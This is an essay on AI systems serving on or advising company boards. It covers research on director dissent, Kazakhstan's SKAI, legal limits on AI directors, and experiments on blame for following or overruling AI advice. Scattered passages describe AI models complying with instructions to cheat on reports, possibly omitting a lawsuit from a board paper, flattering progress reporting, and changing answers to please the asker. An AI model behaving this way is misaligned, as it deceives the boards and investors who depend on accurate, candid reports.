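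The study found that independent directors opposed 859 proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings. An average meeting dealt with 3.6 proposals, so they opposed roughly one proposal in 400. In most of these cases, only one independent director dissented.

The Israeli directors split more than ten times as often as the Chinese directors. Publicity may explain part of the gap, though the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much their business cultures value consensus. The Israeli minutes were confidential, whereas a dissenting vote in China became public and almost always led the market regulator to investigate the company. A Chinese chair therefore had a strong reason to settle an argument before the vote. For this reason, Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, suspect that directors in other countries dissent more often than those in China.

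### Who dissents, and when

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, because some boards face worse proposals than others and counting dissenters across companies could mislead. Younger directors dissented more often, as did those whom newspapers had mentioned favourably or neutrally. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who ran other companies the least. Directors were also more lenient if they came from the same home town, university, military unit or employer as the company's chairman, chief executive or owner.

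Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company. Directors in their first term, who needed management's goodwill to get a second, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their last term.

In the full working paper, Ma and Khanna (2013) report that directors also dissented more often after the chair who had appointed them left. In addition, 27% of dissent came in the 60 days before either the chair or the dissenting director departed. Those 60 days made up only 4% of an average director's tenure, so the rate of dissent was nearly nine times the rate at other times. The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), attributes this to the end of an exchange of favours in which directors support the people who gave them their seats.

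An AI director shares no home town with the chair and is not seeking a second term. This is probably the best argument for having one, because it addresses a cause of silence that researchers have observed on real boards. But somebody still chooses the AI, writes its instructions and decides whether to keep paying for it. If that person is the chief executive, the AI depends on management more completely than any human director does. Birchall reports that one chief executive told Stafford, half joking, that he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI", and asked to pay half of what his directors cost. He said he wanted to make them nervous, but directors who fear being replaced have one more reason to keep quiet.

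Dissent can both harm and help a human director's career, and the two Chinese studies disagree about which effect is larger. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 44.6% of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of other directors, and 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1%. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board. The gain was mostly among directors who were not yet well known. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, which they estimate cost more than 10% of a year's income.

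The studies used different data. Jiang and colleagues tracked individual votes, and they describe Ma and Khanna's study as based on opinions that a board's independent directors had to issue jointly. The findings could also both be true, if dissent ends some directors' careers but builds the reputations of others.

Fear of penalties can also push directors to dissent. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese boards, found that independent directors voted against management more often after a regulator penalised someone in their network for negligence. An AI can't be frightened this way, so it lacks one of human directors' motives for objecting.

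### Objections that never reach a vote

Votes are a poor measure of influence because directors can often get what they want before the vote. The chair or other insiders usually decide what goes on the agenda. If several directors tell the chair privately that a price is too high, she can lower the offer before the meeting, and everyone then votes for it. The recorded vote is unanimous even though the objectors changed the deal.

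In the Israeli minutes, two boards thought that their chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One told its chief executive to write a new budget, which Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted as a disagreement. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors gave way and approved his budget. Someone who saw only that vote would not know that the board had objected.

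Boards can even remove a chief executive without a visible dispute. At one company, the directors privately agreed that the chief executive was wrong for the job, and some of them told him so several times. He found a post elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

Besides voting, boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took some initiative, such as revising the terms of a lease, on another 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. These figures leave out whatever directors and managers settled by telephone.

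Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of this hidden influence in the Chinese votes. Directors in their last term dissented more often than others voting on the same proposal, but that pattern disappeared in comparisons across boards. Jiang and colleagues infer that managers hold back their more doubtful proposals when they face directors ready to confront them. The most effective dissenters may then have few bad proposals left to vote against.

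An AI could have a similar effect. If managers know that it will read every loan agreement and tell the board about any clause that makes debts due early, they have a reason to renegotiate that clause before the meeting. An AI programmed to always object would not give them that reason, because it would object however much they improved the plan.

The same evidence suggests that a board could measure an AI's influence by keeping records of management's first draft of each proposal, the AI's objections and the version the directors finally approved, and comparing them, rather than by counting the AI's votes. If managers often fixed the problems the AI had raised, the AI made a difference even if every vote was unanimous. The board would still have to judge whether the changes were improvements.

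### What a recorded dissent does

When Chinese directors dissented openly, 92% of the proposals they opposed still passed. Only three of the nine members on a typical board were independent, so the independent directors could not have blocked a proposal by themselves.

People outside the boardroom took more notice. During the week of a dissent, newspapers published more than four times as many articles as usual about the company and the disputed subject. The company's shares fell by an average of 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market in the weeks around the announcement. The fall was 3.0% to 3.5% at companies owned mainly by small investors, who have fewer other sources of information. Ma and Khanna estimate a smaller average fall, of 0.97%. After a dissent, banks lent less to the company and regulators punished it more often.

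Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since directors may dissent because they can see trouble coming. Jiang and colleagues concede this about the punishments. But the rise in news coverage came when the companies disclosed the votes, which suggests that people learned something new from the votes themselves.

A recorded objection from an AI could inform investors in the same way, but only if the company published it and investors took it seriously. A human director's dissent attracts attention because it is rare and she may lose her seat over it. Investors would soon ignore an AI that objected to every deal, and one that objected occasionally would need a public record of being right.

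### AI board members before SKAI

In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, made the first well-known claim of an AI director when it announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies to help the firm avoid bad investments. It was not legally a director. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as a board member with observer status and said the human directors had agreed not to invest without its support.

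By that account, VITAL had a kind of veto, but only as long as the directors chose to honour it. It was built before modern LLMs and could not argue its case or answer directors' questions, so it was more like a screening test than a dissenting colleague.

In 2024 International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, created a post of AI board observer for Aiden Insight, a system made by the technology company G42. An observer attends meetings but does not vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that Aiden follows the discussion as it happens, identifies its themes, and offers data, analysis and proposals. It could therefore object while directors are still making up their minds, which VITAL could not. However, this report of what Aiden can do is not evidence that directors act on what it tells them.

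Freebairn told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given an AI a seat and a vote, but said this is "very uncommon". He did not name them. The best-documented case is in Kazakhstan.

### SKAI's seat at Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, controls the national railway and many of the country's largest oil, uranium, power and telecommunications companies. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. On September 26, 2025, the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board.

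The fund presented SKAI to the country's president the following week. According to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI has voting rights and uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. It analyses laws, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008, and runs on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called the appointment "a quantum leap".

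SKAI first took part in a meeting on October 17, 2025. The fund's account, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), describes one contribution by SKAI, a flattering progress report. After the prime minister raised the subject of support for Kazakh producers, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan.

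A dissenter could have asked about the figures in that account. It reports that the number of contracts rose from 414 to 7,227 in a year, while the number of suppliers fell from 516 to 497. The increase in contracts could reflect a misprint or a new way of counting. If the increase was real, the average contract had shrunk to about a tenth of its former value. The account mentions board members' questions about how well projects were going, but none about this increase.

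Birchall reports that Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items" at the meeting. The fund's account mentions no votes. Its annual report for 2025, in the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees*, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, but not how it voted. There appears to be no public record of SKAI voting against a proposal.

That tells us little about whether SKAI can dissent. The board considered about four items per meeting in 2025, so SKAI's six meetings would have covered about 23 items. If the fund's directors disagreed as rarely as the Israeli ones, and each vote was independent, there would be a 46% chance that all 23 votes were unanimous, so the same record would not be unusual for a human director.

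The board's procedures also limit what a dissenter could do. Five of its 21 meetings in 2025 took place in person, and members voted by absentee ballot in the other 16. Three of the seven meetings after SKAI's election seem to have taken place between December 20 and the end of the year, judging by the attendance record of a director who joined on December 20. That pace suggests they were held by ballot rather than as debates. An objection on a ballot may reach the other directors only after they have voted, too late for them to reconsider.

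When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so SKAI's vote could decide a question if they split three to three. By May 2026 there were seven. If all seven vote and split four to three, SKAI can side with the three to produce a tie, but it cannot give them a majority. Either split would be unusual on a board that seldom divides.

It is also unclear in what sense SKAI is independent. According to Ospanov, the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But the *Board of Directors* section of the fund's sustainability report lists four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. SKAI also draws on the board's own past decisions and runs on a computer owned by a company that the board oversees.

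The fund also plans to use the SKAI name and system much more widely. Its Russian-language annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, describes AI assistants for areas including procurement, risk management, legal questions and investment, and the fund intends to combine these assistants into one. If employees use them to write board papers, SKAI may be checking its own model's work.

### Whether SKAI may lawfully vote

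Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person" (Ospanov's translation), and an AI is not a natural person. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a separate law that governs it, under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by its sole shareholder.

Ospanov, whose law firm advises investors in Kazakhstan, is not convinced. The provision the fund cited covers who elects directors, but not who is eligible to be one. Under the same law, ordinary company law applies to the fund unless the fund's law sets a different rule, and it sets none on eligibility. Ospanov argues that if the power to elect directors overrode the usual requirements, the government might also be able to appoint a company as a director, which Kazakh company law does not allow. The country's financial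 regulator has since taken the view that SKAI's appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall.

Even if the appointment were valid, the voting procedure would cause problems. Directors may not delegate their functions, and an absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time. Ospanov asks whether someone else would sign SKAI's ballot and whether SKAI would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. These questions matter in practice because the board decided most of its business by ballot in 2025.

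They also bear on whether SKAI dissents at all. Someone has to upload the papers, phrase the request and pass on the answer. An operator who disliked an answer could reword the question and ask again. Unless the fund keeps and discloses a log of those steps, outsiders cannot tell SKAI's judgement from the operator's.

A court could in principle overturn a board decision that broke the rules. Kazakh law allows a challenge from a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, or from a shareholder whose interests it harmed. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so it seems an unlikely challenger. Ospanov still advises investors who deal with the fund to ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part. The risk is presumably greatest for decisions that would not have passed without SKAI's vote or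 presence.

SKAI has stayed on the board despite these objections. In June 2026 the national railway company applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, and its *Application Proof* had to describe its owner. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis", meant to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. "Pilot" suggests a trial, which needs some measure of success, and publishing SKAI's votes and reasons alongside the board's decisions would be a simple start.

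The fund has since lost Zhakupov, the chief executive who introduced SKAI. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained him and the head of the national railway on November 11, 2026, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Detention does not establish guilt, and no published information links SKAI's votes to the case. The case also cannot show that SKAI missed anything, because it is not public whether the board ever considered the matter under investigation.

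The fund got a new chief executive on December 1, and the government has a month to draw up proposals for reforming it. It is uncertain whether SKAI will keep its seat.

### Whether an AI needs a seat

Lloyds Banking Group has been more cautious. It uses an AI agent to support its board but gives the agent no vote, so the question of who may be a director does not arise. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using AI in this way. Birchall, citing The Times, reports that executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and help reduce human bias.

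An AI that works on the agenda and board papers can also influence a plan while managers are still willing to change it. The record of human directors suggests this is when objections help most. But this influence is harder to see than a vote. If the AI leaves a risk out of its analysis, the directors may never discuss it.

Some legal scholars want to go further, and Zhaoyi Li argues in *Artificial Fiduciaries* that AI systems could serve as independent directors alongside humans. The Chinese evidence helps this argument, since it suggests human directors keep quiet partly because they owe their seats to the people they are supposed to watch. Company law would first have to change in many places. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires directors to be natural persons.

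Critics object that directors have duties as well as judgement to exercise. McEnteggart told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. Li's supporters could answer that the law already treats companies as persons and can hold them to duties. But a court can take a company's money and question its people, and an AI has no money or people of its own unless the law assigns them to it.

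Some jurisdictions let one company serve as a director of another, including the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan's capital with its own company law. A company there might take a board seat and rely on an AI to decide how to vote. The company could be sued as a legal person, but the other directors would in practice be dealing with the people who run the company and its AI.

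A vote adds little to the dissent a good adviser can offer, because one vote seldom changes the result and most objections succeed or fail before anyone votes. The other rights that come with a board seat matter more. A director normally receives the board's papers and can have her objection recorded. In Kazakhstan, voting against a decision also preserves her right to challenge it in court. An adviser has only the access that management allows, and a chief executive who dislikes its objections can stop inviting it to meetings.

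A board could give an AI adviser some of this protection without making it a director. It could adopt a rule that the AI receives every paper the directors receive, that its objections go into the minutes unedited, and that only the independent directors may change its instructions or switch it off.

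## Whether the AI becomes the one to blame

If a board puts its AI's objections in the minutes, shareholders and courts can read them when a deal fails. One prediction is that people who work with a machine will deflect blame by saying they only did what it recommended. The opposite prediction is that they will take the blame for mistakes that were largely the machine's. Both predictions mostly concern machines whose advice people followed. If the AI objected, directors may take more blame because it warned them.

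### The person nearest the machine

The second prediction takes its name from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car also had Volvo's automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but was off whenever Uber's software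 was driving.

The safety driver did fail to brake, but Elish objects that attention shifted to the driver and away from the system's designers, who may have had at least as much control over what happened.

People don't blame the human operator after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and newspaper reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known what was happening, because the machine showed an error that suggested it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault.

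Directors usually have far more control than the safety driver had. They can take weeks over a decision, question the AI and reject its advice, so blaming them for a bad acquisition is often fair. An outside director is more like the people in Elish's cases if management chose the AI, decided what it could read, and gave the director a summary that left out a lawsuit. But Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so her cases can't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

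### Letting a machine do it

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested the first prediction with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would decide if another participant got a bonus. The substitute was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, depending on the chooser's decision and whether it led to a bonus.

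When a machine's answer failed, people gave the chooser an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 when the chooser's own answer failed. When the alternative was a person instead of a machine, the averages were €0.83 after the person's answer failed and €0.73 after the chooser's own failed, a difference that was not significant. After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the amount people gave.

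The evidence for this result is weaker than the title suggests. Feier and colleagues tested the effects of delegating to a machine and to a person separately, and the p-value for the machine was 0.041. A rough comparison of the two effects, using their published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could explain why machines seemed to offer more protection than people.

The participants also made little use of that protection. They delegated to the machine 56.2% of the time and to a person 46.1% of the time, not a significant difference. The number of puzzles they thought they had got wrong mattered more.

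People may behave worse when a machine lets them avoid saying what they want. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people were paid one cent per dot reported for ten die rolls that only they could see. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, and to about 50% when they chose the data that trained it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

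Someone who turns the dial to profit never has to tell the machine to lie. A chief executive could similarly ask an AI for the best possible case for a deal, and the AI might leave out a lawsuit without being told to. But boards talk to LLMs in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines this way, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and there was no evidence that people requested more cheating from machines than from other people.

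But when instructed to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, while many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though it lost them money. Those models are old, and explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance. Still, an employee who refuses to write a misleading board paper is also a dissenter, and a company may lose that dissent if it gives the job to an AI.

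### Taking advice and rejecting it

A board that asks an AI for advice still makes the decision itself. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) came closest to testing what happens when someone hears a warning and goes ahead anyway. Decision-makers in the study could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, recommending one of these options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing each choice, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent.

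They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 when the advice had been to act selfishly, and 6.12 when it had been to act generously. Advice to act selfishly reduced punishment by about 20%, and advice to act generously increased it by about 13%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

People also punished decision-makers slightly more for a generous choice if they had rejected advice to be selfish. Part of the penalty may therefore be for ignoring any advice, even bad advice. If so, a director could be punished slightly for rightly dismissing a mistaken objection. However, each evaluator judged every combination of advice and choice, which may have made the advice seem more important than it would to someone judging a single case.

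Legal scholars have worried about this kind of penalty for judges. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm rated as dangerous, and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described to Americans a case in which a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. An algorithm had recommended probation in some versions and prison in others.

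In the first study, with 2,765 people, the judge got slightly more blame than a judge who had decided alone, 9% more for following the algorithm and 6% more for overruling it. In a second study, with 1,423 people, neither following nor overruling the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Some respondents seem to have thought a judge who followed the algorithm was neglecting her duty to use her own judgement, though Ozer and colleagues warn that their evidence for this explanation is not very robust.

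*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* had a different result. Its participants read about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, and they held the human less responsible if an AI had been involved. The reduction was about as large with a human adviser. The studies disagree about whether advice reduces the blame on the person advised, but three of them found that an AI's advice has about the same effect as a person's.

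Officials may act as if an AI will be blamed for their mistakes, whatever the public thinks. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. They may also have simply found the recommendation informative.

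### The radiologist who overruled the AI

The strongest evidence of a penalty for overruling an AI comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly 75% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with just over 56% when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

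The table sets these results beside those for selfish choices, counting only advice from AI, and for the judge:

| | AI supported the decision | No AI | AI opposed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spent on punishing a selfish choice | 4.33 | 5.41 | 6.03 |
| Mock jurors who sided with the patient | 50% | 56% | nearly 75% |
| Blame on the judge, first study | 9% higher | – | 6% higher |

The radiologist may have suffered more than the judge because the bleeding was already there on the scan and the AI had found it, while nobody could have known on the day of the hearing that the driver would kill someone. If that explanation is right, a board would take more blame for dismissing an AI's warning about a clause in a loan agreement than for dismissing its doubts about whether a merger would work.

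It may also matter whether the AI was recommending the usual course. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The 1,202 Americans in the study rated how reasonable the doctor had been on a scale of 1 to 7:

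| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended an unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting the AI made the doctor look worse only when its advice matched normal practice. This held for both 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The study ruled out a medium or large difference for unusual advice, but not a small one.

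This suggests that an AI's objection would count most against a board's directors when a careful person would have raised it anyway, such as an objection that nobody had obtained an independent valuation. Directors who rejected an unconventional objection to an ordinary deal might face little extra blame.

### How responsible the members feel

People who feel less responsible for a decision may check it less, so the problem goes beyond blame from outsiders. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the worry that doctors become less vigilant when they share responsibility with hospitals and software developers. Board members already share responsibility with each other, and an AI might seem to divide it further.

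However, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people took more responsibility for a bad outcome when their partner was an AI. They imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI or a colleague, then rated how responsible they were from 0 to 100. People may feel that an AI can't share the responsibility for a bad loan the way a colleague can. These ratings may not predict how carefully people would check a real loan. The students who relied on Skitka's monitoring aid made more errors when they felt that it had taken over responsibility.

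Leib and colleagues found that evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's, but did not punish them more. The researchers also cite earlier work in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. A chief executive who wants protection from blame may therefore still pay a consulting firm to approve a deal.

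### What an objection on file does to a board

None of these experiments tested a board whose AI had argued against its plan, so what follows is inference. The public probably blames directors a little less for a deal that an AI supported, and more for one that it opposed. Directors who expect this have a reason to give in to an AI's objections even when they believe the objections are wrong.

Suppose a director's reputation gains one point if a deal succeeds and loses three if it fails. She comes out ahead on average if the deal has more than a 75% chance of success. Now suppose a recorded objection would increase her loss by a third, to four points. That is roughly how much more often the mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding. She now needs a chance of more than 80%, so she would vote against a deal with a 78% chance. If the AI objects to every deal, its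 objection changes only how much reputation she would lose if the deal failed.

She would take little blame for being too cautious, since few people would find out that the deal would have worked. Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiments with mock jurors, sees the same incentive in radiology. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes him as saying that if radiologists disagree with an AI and are wrong, "this will be used against you". Patients then pay for the extra scans and tests. If boards behaved the same way, shareholders would lose the gains from good deals the boards turned down.

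Directors could also protect themselves by keeping the AI's objections off the record. They might drop the AI from the meeting, consult it privately, or keep rewording the question until it approves and put only the last answer in the minutes. The last option would let them cite the AI's approval in their defense even though it had first objected. It would also be easy, because LLMs readily change their answers to suit the person asking.

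A record can mislead people who read it later, too. If an AI objects to 20 acquisitions and four of them fail, all four failures have a warning on file. A journalist investigating one will find a warning that the board ignored, and may not hear about the 16 objections that were wrong. A board can reduce this problem by counting all the AI's objections, including the wrong ones. In the brain-bleed case, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI missed such bleeding.

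### What the law expects of directors

Courts in many countries give directors some protection when an honest decision turns out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will generally not second-guess directors who took reasonable steps to inform themselves, had no undisclosed personal interest in the decision, and had a rational basis for believing it was good for the company. Without this protection, directors might refuse to take any risk, because a judge who knows how a deal ended can easily find reasons against it.

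The rule protects directors who exercised judgement, so it may not protect those who left the judgement to an AI. Davison (2026) explains in *AI in the boardroom: The personal liability of the board* how this applies in South Africa, where section 76 of the Companies Act requires directors to act in good faith, in the company's best interests, and with reasonable care, skill and diligence. Elani Vogel of the consultancy Loxton Forensics told Davison that directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the rule's protection, and could then be personally liable under section 77.

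Directors can still rely on information from other people, but they must give it due consideration and use their own judgement, as the judge said in the 1980 case Fisheries Development Corporation v Jorgensson. In a December 2025 article published by the University of Fort Hare, legal scholars argue that directors may not delegate their duties to an AI, because they may delegate them only to a human being or a legal entity such as a company.

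Vogel proposes having a human expert check the AI's output before the board's directors consider it and make up their own minds. This could catch mistakes if the expert has the time and skill to find them. But it could also create the kind of job Elish warns about, in which someone signs off on a system that others chose and takes the blame when it fails.

Leib and colleagues mention that courts have already fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for submitting documents containing false information from AI tools. Nobody can sue the AI or disqualify it from serving as a director, so people who lose money will pursue the directors, the company or perhaps the AI's maker.

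The same principles should apply when an AI objects, though the South African case concerned information from people. Directors don't have to obey an adviser. A director who read the AI's objection, asked the finance director to check it and wrote down why she disagreed would have good evidence that she took care. If she never replied to it, a claimant could use her silence as evidence against her. If she dropped a deal just because the AI opposed it, she would also be adopting the AI's judgement as her own, although shareholders will seldom sue over a deal that never happened.

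### Whether the record makes boards more accountable

Supporters of recorded objections can reply that directors should worry about ignoring a good warning. If an AI points out that a company's debts fall due in March and the board buys the company anyway, shareholders ought to be able to find out that the board was warned. Fear of having to explain themselves might make directors read the objection properly. On this view, the higher punishment in the experiment by Leib and colleagues was reasonable, because someone who has heard the case against a selfish choice has less excuse for making it.

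This argument is good when the objection is sound and specific, but weaker when the objector is programmed to warn about every deal. The benefit also depends on outsiders judging how the board dealt with the objection, not just whether the AI turned out to be right.

There is some evidence that people consider how a decision was made. In the later experiment that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled an AI and missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards, 53% did. The outcome and the AI's warning were the same in both versions.

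*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, leaves open whether the second look or the early opinion made the difference. A board could do both by having directors write down their views before seeing the AI's objection, then answer it in writing. Overruling the AI would then look less careless, so directors would feel less pressure to give in to it. But they might learn to write replies that protect them in court without reconsidering the deal.

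A fuller record could also protect people who had little control. If the minutes show which documents the AI read, what it was told to do and who told it, an outside director can prove that management kept information about a lawsuit from both her and the AI. That kind of information came out two months after the crash in Arizona, when the police chief had already pointed to the driver.
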